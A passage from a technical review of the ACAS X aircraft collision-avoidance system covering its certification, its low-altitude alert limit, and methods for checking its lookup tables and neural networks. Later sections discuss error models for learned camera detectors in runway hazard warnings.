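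Stroeve also tested ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which gives remote pilots earlier guidance on keeping well clear of other traffic. In one simulation, two drones flying at the same speed converged at an angle of 45 degrees, and one pilot followed the guidance strictly. That pilot's drone kept turning away and back again but never got past the other. Each instruction kept the drones apart, but when both pilots followed the guidance, the drones pushed each other away and neither reached its destination. A pilot using judgment might break the cycle, but an automatic system that followed the guidance exactly might not.

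### From a standard to the cockpit

RTCA, the American standards body for aviation electronics, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly published the standard for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo in October 2018. The American edition is DO-385. According to EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019), an amendment soon followed to correct problems that came up when companies first built the system. The FAA's technical order TSO-C219, dated 28 February 2020, describes the further revised version that EUROCONTROL tested. The current American standard is DO-385A, and the European edition of the same revision dates from June 2023.

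The standard gives manufacturers the alerting method as computer code and the logic table as a data file. Stroeve counts 362 algorithms across 489 pages, plus 80 MB of tables that RTCA distributes separately. The equivalent document for TCAS II describes its rules in 744 pages of diagrams.

A manufacturer can therefore reproduce every alert, but the standard leaves out the probabilistic model and the costs the designers used to compute the table. An outside engineer can see that the system selects a descent in a given situation but cannot recompute the table with a different pilot model or a higher alert cost. Independent groups can still test how the system behaves, as the European studies did, but without those details it is much harder to tell whether a weakness comes from the model, the costs or the grid.

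The table also creates a new kind of installation error. SESAR advised certifiers to check that the file has not been corrupted before a manufacturer loads it into the unit. A reader would be much less likely to notice a damaged number in the table than a damaged rule.

ICAO approved ACAS X internationally by amending its standards to treat ACAS X and TCAS II version 7.1 as two ways of meeting the same requirement. European law specifically named version 7.1, so ACAS Xa needed a rule change. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, proposed that change in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023). Its compliance text lets operators carry either system. According to EASA, ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS II for European airspace.

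In simulations and a workshop with airspace users, ACAS Xo was technically feasible but showed no obvious benefit in Europe, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results.

Approval does not oblige airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. SESAR expected them to adopt it voluntarily, mainly on new aircraft, over two or three decades. It judged the total cost to airlines to be high and could not put a value on the benefits. It also thought the change would be so gradual that pilots and controllers might not notice the drop in nuisance alerts. An airline therefore has little immediate reason to replace a working TCAS II unit, even if ACAS Xa would disturb its crews less.

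Slow adoption also delays the evidence. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues does not give the number of aircraft flying with ACAS Xa or an alert rate from airline service. Until such figures appear, the 60% reduction remains a well-tested prediction. The data should be fairly easy to collect, because both TCAS II and ACAS Xa broadcast a report each time they issue an RA. SESAR noted, however, that ground stations would need updating to read the ACAS Xa reports, which use a different format.

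EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its time in service, partly because the tracking software had received much less testing than the alerting logic. Engineers had simulated the logic on encounters equivalent to billions of flight hours, but had tested the trackers on only tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. Two recent faults in the tracking software of TCAS II units went undetected despite careful validation, and took more than a year to find and correct.

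### The Washington collision and the low-altitude limit

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington and a US Army helicopter collided about 300 ft above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but TCAS II gives no RAs so close to the ground.

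ACAS Xa on the jet would probably not have given an RA either. The development version that Asmar described gave no RAs below about 1,000 ft, and Castle also mentioned such a limit in a 2014 talk, according to AeroSafety World. Below that limit, the system gives no RA even if a collision is certain.

A minimum altitude for alerts makes sense because an instruction to descend can be dangerous near the ground, and aircraft around an airport often fly close together on purpose. Katz and colleagues report that a trial with airline crews in the 1980s led the designers of TCAS II to raise its minimum. The designers judged that alerts at those heights did more harm than good, and ACAS X kept a similar limit.

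The usual tests could hardly show whether that judgment still holds. They compare ACAS X with TCAS II, which has a similar limit, so any protection lost to the limit cancels out. EUROCONTROL generated encounters only at 1,000 ft and above, which excludes collisions like the one in Washington. But in Smith's simulations of parallel runways, both NMACs left in the tuning set happened below the limit.

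Designers could keep the ban on descend RAs but replace the ban on climb RAs with a high but finite penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.3 for a climb RA near the ground, the system would give the RA only if it lowered the probability of an NMAC by more than 30 percentage points. This would still remove most nuisance alerts while allowing an RA when a collision was nearly certain. To choose the penalty, designers would need data on encounters below 1,000 ft, including those on helicopter routes and during aborted landings, and an estimate of how dangerous a sudden climb is during an approach.

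ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, was not yet available when Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025. It would give helicopter crews their own RAs, with gentler climbs and descents than ACAS Xa, and would also use turns. The usual objection to low-altitude RAs is weaker for turns because they don't bring the aircraft closer to the ground. But helicopters often spend most of a flight below 1,000 ft, and a version with the same altitude limit as ACAS Xa would have given no RA over the Potomac.

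## How can a table or a neural network be checked before it issues alerts?

In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that engineers might be unable to follow an optimized logic. One option was to use the computed logic only as a guide for writing rules by hand, which regulators could certify as before. The resulting system would have performed worse and taken longer to develop. They concluded that if aircraft were to use the table itself, confidence in it would have to come from the soundness of the method that produced it and from rigorous testing.

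Simulation tests only the encounters it samples, so other groups have tried to cover every encounter within a simplified model or to search for encounters that end badly.

### Proving where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used mathematical proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). A hybrid system models both continuous motion, such as an aircraft's climb, and separate decisions, such as a new advisory.

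Checking the table entry by entry was infeasible. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, count 29,212,664 regions between its grid points and at least half a trillion cases to consider. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out, independently of the table, an advisory's safe region, which is the set of situations in which that advisory is certain to prevent an NMAC.

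Suppose two level aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and the ownship receives an advisory to climb. The slowest compliant response is to wait five seconds and then accelerate upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 ft/min, gaining 39 ft, and then 2.4 seconds at that rate to gain the remaining 61 ft of the 100 ft it needs. If the intruder flies straight on, the climb is safe when the advisory comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, and a faster response only adds separation.

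The proof uses symbols instead of numbers, so it covers all speeds, distances and advisories and still applies if a later version changes a value. The theorem states that no NMAC can occur if the encounter starts in a safe region and the system issues only advisories that are safe in the current situation. A second form allows an advisory that is safe only for a limited time, provided a later one can keep the aircraft safe after that. ACAS X needs this form because it often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it.

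Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with ACAS X and found situations in which its advisory conflicted with the theorem. Such a conflict is not necessarily a mistake, because the cost function allows a small chance of an NMAC in return for fewer or milder alerts, while the theorem allows none. Engineers have to examine each conflict and decide whether it is a fault or an intended trade-off.

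The original theorem also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line, the same assumption that made TCAS II fragile. Cleaveland and colleagues removed it by modelling the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. Their intruder can change its vertical speed or horizontal direction, but only within set limits, because no system can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. The new theorems are weaker in one respect, because they establish only that the ownship always has some manoeuvre that prevents an NMAC, whereas the older ones cover every permitted way of following the advisory.

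Guarding against the worst case would bring back many nuisance alerts. An intruder flying level 500 ft below could accelerate upwards at a quarter of g to 2,500 ft/min and come within 100 ft in about 12 seconds. A system that had to rule this out would alert in much of the visual-separation traffic that already accounts for half of TCAS II's alerts in the United States. The proofs are therefore more useful for finding questionable advisories than for deciding when to alert.

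Safety proofs now take less work to produce. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method for automatically deriving an explicit formula for the safe region from the aircraft's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) covers cases where engineers rewrite a model they have already verified. In its ACAS X example, one definition of the safe region requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every moment, and another gives the region's boundaries directly. Once the safety theorem is proved for the first definition, it can be extended to the second with little extra work.

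### Calculating the probability of a failure

Because ACAS X deals in probabilities, and a proof gives only a yes or a no, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) used probabilistic model checking in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. This method calculates the exact probability of a specified event within a model. They rebuilt the 2011 version of the logic, making the random accelerations √3 times larger than the printed values to give the intended variance.

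Once the table is complete, the advisory in each state is fixed, and each state leads to the next with known probabilities. The program works backwards from the last step, as dynamic programming does, but calculates a probability instead of a cost. In the small three-step example, two aircraft at the same altitude had an expected cost of 0.175. This calculation splits that cost into a 0.0625 probability of an NMAC and an average of 1.125 steps with an advisory, at a cost of 0.1 per step.

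Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first calculated the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the aircraft met, it was 6.92 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded at once, it fell to 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. In the model, nearly all of the risk from that state therefore came from pilots not responding at once.

The program can also print the most likely path to a failure. In one such path with an immediate response, the ownship was climbing at 2,500 ft/min and would have passed well above the intruder, so the system gave no alert. The intruder then began to climb too. The system advised a descent when the ownship was only 50 ft above the intruder, and strengthened the advisory a second later. At that moment the intruder's climb began to slow, and the aircraft ended up 100 ft apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou were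 encouraged that even the most likely failure required the intruder to change its vertical rate twice, at exactly the wrong times.

The policy plots have a gap just before a collision, where the logic issues no advisory. The chance of reaching a state with no advisory and more than a 10% risk of a near mid-air collision was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

A third check concerned split advisories, in which the system withdraws an alert and then issues another. In one path, the logic advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew it, and a second later advised a descent. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the cost function was responsible. Under the 2011 costs, reversing an advisory has a cost of 0.01. Withdrawing it for one second and then issuing a new one has a cost of 0.0099, which is 0.01 for the new alert minus a reward of 0.0001 for the silent second. The logic could therefore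 lower its total cost slightly by replacing a reversal with a withdrawal and a new alert. The online cost for rapid restarts, which Asmar described in 2013, removes this advantage.

Model checking also showed that the results depend on the grid. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the table on a finer grid with the same costs, the total cost improved, as expected, but the table issued fewer alerts and the probability of an NMAC rose. Costs tuned on one grid therefore need retuning on another. After retuning, tables with a finer grid for altitude alone had about 15% fewer NMACs than the original table at a similar alert rate, while a finer grid for the vertical rates alone reduced NMACs by only about 0.5%.

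Even the ranking of two tables could change with the grid's resolution. On a medium grid, a retuned table beat the original on every measure, but on a finer grid it produced slightly more alerts and reversals than the original. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore recommended making the final comparison in simulation, which needs no grid. The calculated probabilities are exact only for the gridded model, which assumes random accelerations and simple pilot behavior.

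### Searching for the likeliest failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, to look for failures in a realistic simulator. The program being trained does not fly the aircraft. It chooses the chance events in the encounter, such as when an aircraft turns or changes its climb, and tries to cause an NMAC. Lee and colleagues gave it this reward:

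reward = Σₜ log *pₜ* + (*R* if an NMAC occurs, or −*d* if not)

Here *pₜ* measures how likely the chosen events are at step *t*, *R* is a bonus for an NMAC, and *d* is the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. The last term steers the search towards near misses. The first term favours more probable failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For instance, a failure that needs two events with a probability of 0.1 each scores −4.6 on this term, while one that needs a single event with a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9.

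The search works without access to the system's internals. The FAA gave Lee and colleagues development versions of ACAS X as compiled programs. Their search chose the simulator's random seeds, tried thousands of sequences of seeds, and spent more time on the promising ones.

A search by Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. They chose starting positions likely to lead to an NMAC and then searched for ways to cause one, so these figures are not failure rates. The other encounters are not proven safe either, because the search may have missed a failure.

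In several failures, the system advised one aircraft to climb away from another, but the two crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. The system then reversed its advice, but too late.

The most useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates its advisories in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and stayed level, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) followed. The development team already knew about the problem and was working on it. The cause was in the coordination rules, which a proof about the table would not have covered.

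Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each:

| Result | NMACs found | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS II succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS II fails, ACAS X succeeds | 39 | 22 |

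The second column is the better guide, because paths from the same starting position tend to be similar. ACAS X does better in both columns, as it did in the ordinary simulations.

Lee and colleagues attribute some of ACAS X's failures to its alerting later to avoid unnecessary alerts. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 4,800 ft/min. TCAS II alerted early enough to prevent an NMAC, but ACAS X did not. Lee and colleagues consider the encounters in which ACAS X failed extremely rare in practice. Their simulated sensors had no errors and their simulated pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by slow pilots, which accounted for most of the risk in the model-checking study.

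### Replacing the table with a neural network

The horizontal advisory table for ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, is too big for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues judged that a version below 120 MB would fit on older certified hardware.

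The five scores are for no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce them from the same seven variables that index the table. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and only those need storing. Theirs had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. A decision tree of nearly 100 MB still chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations.

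A network can reproduce the table's scores closely and still give the wrong advice. If the table scores a left turn at 0.80 and a right turn at 0.79, an error of 0.02 can reverse the choice. Ordinary training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and the resulting network kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by adding a larger penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. Over all situations, including the many with no alert, the network differed from the table in 2.02%, or about 2.4 million grid points.

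These differences did no harm overall in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The network had 18% fewer NMACs, 4% fewer alerts and 7% fewer reversals than the table. Julian and colleagues explain that the network gives a smooth result between grid points, whereas the table uses the value at the nearest grid point.

But the network took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. Deleting its least important connections didn't save enough time, since the errors had doubled by the time 60% were gone. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they were slightly faster than the table. The next results come from 10 million encounters and a revised table:

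| Logic | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First set of 45 networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After training with online costs | 145 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first set of networks had a quarter more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table and 76% more reversals. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert too early, which applied only within a sharply bounded band of positions. The networks smoothed out the band's edges and also made errors elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed this penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it to the networks' output.

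The second cause was the training method, which exaggerated the gap between the best advisory and the rest and so made the networks' choices harder to change. As a result, the online costs, which ACAS Xu adds in flight to avoid dropping strong advisories too soon, no longer had their full effect. The solution was to train the networks on the advisories that the table gives with the online costs included. The final version was about as safe as the table, with slightly fewer alerts but still 16% more reversals. Because the networks agreed well with the table on average, both faults showed up only in simulation of the whole system.

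### Proving properties of the network

An engineer can check a table at every grid point but can't test a network on every input, because there are infinitely many. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for checking all the inputs in a chosen range at once and applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks.

A property consists of a range of inputs and a claim about the output. One property checked is that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The verification program looks for a counterexample, an input in that range for which another advisory has a better score. If none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

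These networks are hard to check because each had 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any one combination of these two cases across the units, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods solve quickly, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule for some units and repairs them one at a time. It considers both cases for a unit only if repeated repairs fail. Each such split also restricts other units, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

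The team tested ten properties, four of them on at least 36 networks each and the other six on a single network each:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "no alert" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, "no alert" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network always alerts (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
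| The advisory is consistent within one region (six properties) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample and five ran out of time. Some were slow, and one of the consistency properties took 50 hours to check on a single network.

The 35 refutations in the second row did not lead to any repairs. The networks tend to continue the previous advisory, even against a distant intruder, and the team decided this was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong. Because people write these properties by hand, the properties can contain the same kind of mistaken expectation as a hand-written alerting rule.

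The refutation in the last row revealed a real fault in the network. When vertical separation was large and a weak left turn had already been advised, the network should have either kept advising that turn or ended the alert. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

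*Reluplex* also reports whether small changes in the input could change the advisory at each of five arbitrary points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the inputs changed the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could change it, but a change of 0.025 could not. This sensitivity isn't always a defect, because every alerting policy has boundaries where the advice has to change.

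The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and their co-authors monitored the rounding errors and corrected for them, but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee that the proofs were correct.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Proving a property of a network shows what it does at one moment, but not that the aircraft will stay apart. For example, a network could satisfy the rule "always alert when an intruder is directly ahead" by advising a left turn one second and a right turn the next, which would keep the aircraft on roughly the same course.

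The complete system also switches among 45 networks as the encounter develops, averages their scores over uncertain positions and adds the online costs. None of the ten properties covers those steps. The proofs do not apply directly to the networks in the 2018 paper either, because those had 270 hidden units each, not 300.

*Reluplex* suggests combining its method with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, a set of slides, presents a classification that could connect the two. It sorts situations by what the intruder could do in the worst case:

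- **Safeable:** whatever the system does now, it can still avoid the intruder at the next step.
- **Critical:** it can still do so at the next step only if it acts correctly now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now can guarantee avoidance.
- **Fail:** a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

If a network acts correctly in every critical situation, an encounter that starts in a safeable or critical situation can never become unsafe, so it is enough to check single decisions rather than whole encounters. The guarantee depends on which manoeuvres the model includes for the intruder and the pilot. Including more manoeuvres makes more situations critical, so the network has to alert more often to pass the check.

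The ACAS Xu networks were among the first test cases for neural network verification, and a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues credits them with helping to start the field. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that it can work on real systems. The networks had not replaced the tables by 2022, when Cone, Owen and colleagues wrote in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* that lookup tables remained the solution for avionics hardware.

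### Learning the policy without a table

ACAS Xu has separate tables for horizontal and vertical advisories because a single table for both would take up terabytes. Cone and colleagues tried to replace the table with a neural network that learns from experience. Such a network needs no grid, so it could in principle choose combined manoeuvres such as "climb and turn left".

Cone and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, which starts with a network that makes random choices. Training runs the network through simulated encounters, penalizes it for near mid-air collisions, alerts, reversals and ended alerts, and adjusts its estimates of which actions lead to lower penalties. An earlier attempt at Lincoln Laboratory had performed worse than ACAS Xu, partly because nobody had tuned the penalties. Cone and colleagues tuned theirs with a surrogate model, much as the designers of ACAS X had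 done.

They compared each measure with ACAS Xu's result and calculated

score = (*R*² − 1) / 2

where *R* is the learned policy's rate divided by that of ACAS Xu, and a lower score is better. A policy with twice as many reversals scores 1.5 on that measure, while one with half as many scores only −0.375. Outstanding results on one measure therefore cannot easily make up for poor results on another. In the total, Cone and colleagues gave alerts a weight of 80%, reversals 15% and NMACs only 5%, because many of the learned policies avoided NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter. They suspected the training data, in which about 40% of encounters led to an NMAC if the ownship did nothing.

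A more basic problem was that the same penalties could produce very different policies. Training begins from random values and uses random samples, so Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each penalty setting and kept the best. With one setting, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Dynamic programming, by contrast, always produces the same table from the same model and penalties. The instability also caused the surrogate model to keep selecting erratic settings that weren't worth exploring, so the team had to choose some settings by hand.

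After 147 rounds, they picked a fairly stable setting and compared its best network with ACAS Xu:

| Logic | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 983 | 19.5% | 0.29% |
| Learned policy, tuned | 2,400 | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| Learned policy, untuned | 6,200 | 16.0% | 1.87% |

Tuning cut NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but increased alerts by a third. The learned policy was still worse than ACAS Xu on all three measures, with 2.4 times as many NMACs. The team had tuned the policy on these same encounters, so the comparison somewhat favours it. The policy also tended to begin with a combined manoeuvre, such as turning right and descending, whereas the designers of ACAS X prefer to start with one direction and add the other only if necessary.

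The gap may be due more to the training method and computing effort than to a limit of neural networks, because Julian and colleagues' networks matched the ACAS Xu table closely when trained to copy it. A copy is also easier to check, since engineers can compare it with the original at every grid point. A policy learned from scratch has no original to compare with, so a strange advisory may be either a mistake or an improvement. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues still describe deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance as often brittle and in need of careful tuning to be safe.

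## Which parts of the method carry over to alerts from learned models?

Aviation is preparing for alerts that depend on learned models, which are trained on examples. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists camera systems that detect other aircraft or an obstructed runway among the expected uses. How much the designers of these systems can take from ACAS X depends partly on whether it is itself a learned system, and published descriptions disagree about that.

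### Is ACAS X machine learning?

MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the systems as using "machine learning to optimize traffic alerts". Several links to machine learning support this description. Katz and colleagues connect the first proposals for a computed logic to the arrival of modern machine learning. The encounter models are Bayesian networks that a program fits to radar tracks, and the surrogate model in the tuning process improves with each simulation. Reinforcement learning and the dynamic programming behind ACAS X both use the Bellman equation. Cone and colleagues gave their neural network the same kind of decision problem as ACAS X, and trained it to match the immediate penalty plus its own estimate of later penalties.

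EASA's definitions suggest that the ACAS X logic table is not machine learning. Waller defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves with exposure to data, and puts "search and optimisation methods" in a separate branch of AI based on logic and knowledge. Dynamic programming computes the table from a finished model, so another year of radar recordings would leave it unchanged unless engineers used them to revise the model or the costs. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, aims to introduce machine learning into PYCASX, an open-source collision avoidance system, to save memory, which implies that the system was not already machine learning.

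The tables in ACAS Xa are therefore better described as optimization than as machine learning. Learning helped to produce the test encounters and to search for good costs, but people specified the model from which the tables were computed. The neural networks for ACAS Xu are machine learning by any definition. Their task was unusually easy, though, because the table supplied the right answer for every training example, whereas a network that has to recognise a truck on a wet runway has no such table to learn from.

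In ACAS Xa, regulators accepted a set of decisions that a computer had worked out from a stated model, which is different from accepting a system that learned from examples to recognize hazards.

### What a learned warning would need

Suppose a camera watches the runway as an airliner approaches, and a trained network reports whether a vehicle or another aircraft is on it. If the danger is great enough, the system tells the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. To design this warning by the same method as ACAS X, an engineer would need seven things:

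| Requirement | What the designers of ACAS X had |
|---|---|
| A model of how the hazard develops | Five variables and the physics of climbing and descending aircraft |
| A model of the detector's errors | Typical error sizes for distance, bearing and altitude |
| A model of the crew's response | Recordings of what pilots did after TCAS II alerts |
| Agreed costs | One clear harm, the NMAC, and TCAS II's record as a minimum standard |
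| A policy solved in advance | A table small enough to compute on a desktop machine |
| A test of whether each alert was necessary | Simulations with and without the system |
| Recorded operations | More than 100,000 encounters with TCAS II alerts |

How the hazard develops is the easiest part of this example to model. It depends on a few variables with familiar physics: the airliner's height, speed and distance from the runway, and the position and speed of anything on the runway. The policy needs only the positions that the network extracts from the image, not the image itself.

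*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) uses this arrangement to detect other aircraft. A network draws a box around any aircraft it finds in a camera image. The system then estimates the aircraft's relative position and velocity, and a controller loosely based on ACAS X selects a vertical manoeuvre.

Other learned warnings lack such a model. Waller also lists detecting wildlife on runways, and it is much harder to give probabilities for where a flock of birds will be in 20 seconds than for where an airliner will be. A network could learn to predict the flock's movement, but the designer would then also need a model of the prediction's errors.

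### Describing the detector's errors

A transponder reply leaves little doubt that an aircraft exists, so the belief state in ACAS X mostly describes where the aircraft is and what will happen next. With a camera, the main uncertainty is often whether anything is there. *TRIM* (2026), a method for monitoring object detectors in self-driving vehicles, points out that neural networks can make wrong detections with high confidence. They may also miss an object without producing even a weak detection, leaving no low confidence score to serve as a warning.

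Error rates change with conditions too. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a study of hazard warnings for vehicles, measured how often a camera detector missed a known vehicle. The miss rate was 4% straight ahead in clean images, 14% at 20 to 30 degrees to the side, and 97% under the heaviest artificial noise.

How much an empty result lowers the chance of an obstruction depends on the detector's miss rate. Suppose the runway has a 0.01 chance of being obstructed, and the detector gives a false alarm on 5% of clear runways. With a 4% miss rate, an empty result lowers the chance of an obstruction to about 0.0004. With a 97% miss rate, it stays at about 0.01. A system that used one average miss rate would underestimate the risk after an empty result in fog and overestimate it in sunshine.

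A learned detector can become less confident as the hazard gets closer. In one driving scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), confidence rose and then fell. At the car's stopping distance of about 26 metres, it was roughly 0.05, below the required 0.75. A policy that waits for a better view would wait too long in such a case.

Confidence also does not measure danger. In tests with robots, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that detection confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. A safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would have been smallest for the type of obstacle that came closest. This supports the way ACAS X separates the probability of each situation from the penalty assigned to it, whereas a system that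 alerts whenever confidence passes a limit mixes the two.

The simplest way to get a usable error model is to make it deliberately pessimistic. For a learned aircraft detector, *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) assumed a detection probability that falls linearly with distance and is zero outside a fixed range. This model is easy to compute with, but it depends only on distance, so it cannot represent glare, rain or a cluttered background.

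Training data can also distort the probabilities. Of the first 50,000 encounters in the set that Cone and colleagues used, only 544, or 1.1%, would have ended in an NMAC without a system. In their training simulations, the figure was about 40%. If a classifier trained on the 40% mix gave a hazard a probability of 0.77, the correct probability for the 1.1% mix would be about 0.05. Designers can correct for this if they know how common the hazard is in service, but that rate is uncertain for a rare hazard.

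### When a second detection repeats the first mistake

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second detection before alerting. This helps less if the second detection's errors are correlated with those of the first.

If the prior probability of an obstruction is 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, a detection is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely with an obstruction as without one, so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of 0.15. A second, independent detection multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 0.77.

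But suppose the first detection came from a patch of glare, and the glare is still there in the next image. The network will make the same mistake again. If the second result always repeats the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.15. Cases in between are more realistic. The table shows what happens if the second result copies the first with a certain probability and is otherwise independent. The last two columns are for 10,000 approaches, 100 of them to an obstructed runway (far more than in real traffic), with a warning after two detections in a row:

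| Chance that the second result is a copy | Probability of an obstruction after two detections | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 81 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 82 | 72 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 86 | 260 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 90 | 495 |

A designer who assumed independence would expect 25 false warnings and could get 20 times as many. Even a 10% chance of copying nearly triples the number of false warnings.

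Wrongly treating errors as independent also affects the decision to wait. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and a go-around 0.2, and a go-around one image later would still prevent the collision. After one detection, the expected penalty is 0.2 for warning at once and 0.15 for never warning. If the errors are independent, waiting for the second image lowers it to 0.05, because a clear second image usually removes the need for a warning. If the second result always matches the first, the system still waits, gets its second detection and warns every time. Its penalty is then 0.2, which is worse than never warning. QMDP has this fault in a stronger form because it assumes that all uncertainty will be gone a second later.

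The same error sometimes persists over many consecutive images. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that a tracking program kept about 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds, or 39 images. If errors were independent and occurred in 5% of images, the chance of 39 in a row would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. Misses also persist, because a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats this correlation as the main technical difficulty in its safety guarantee, and therefore gives repeated observations less weight than independent ones. According to *TRIM*, most existing monitors for such detectors check each image in isolation, so they cannot use an error's history to recognise it.

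Wrongly assuming independence does not always make a system overconfident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested the assumption with a hidden "nuisance event" that corrupted several features of a scene together. The system kept a set of possible situations large enough to hold a chosen share of the probability. The set's actual share stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the calculated share, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. Committing to one situation failed badly under the same errors. The test covered correlations between features of one scene, not between successive images, but the result favours ACAS X's weighted belief state over a single best guess. An alerting system with such an oversized set would have to allow for many hazards that are not there, so it would probably give more unnecessary alerts.

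The belief state in ACAS X includes whether the pilot is responding, which is a hidden condition that persists over time. A designer could treat glare the same way and divide the probability among three situations: an obstruction, a clear runway, and a clear runway with glare. Repeated detections in the same light would fit both an obstruction and glare, so they would stop raising the probability of an obstruction. This requires one more variable and data on how often glare occurs and how long it lasts. It also helps only with causes of error that someone has anticipated. A radar that fails for different reasons would add more information than further images from the same camera.

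### The crew's response and the costs

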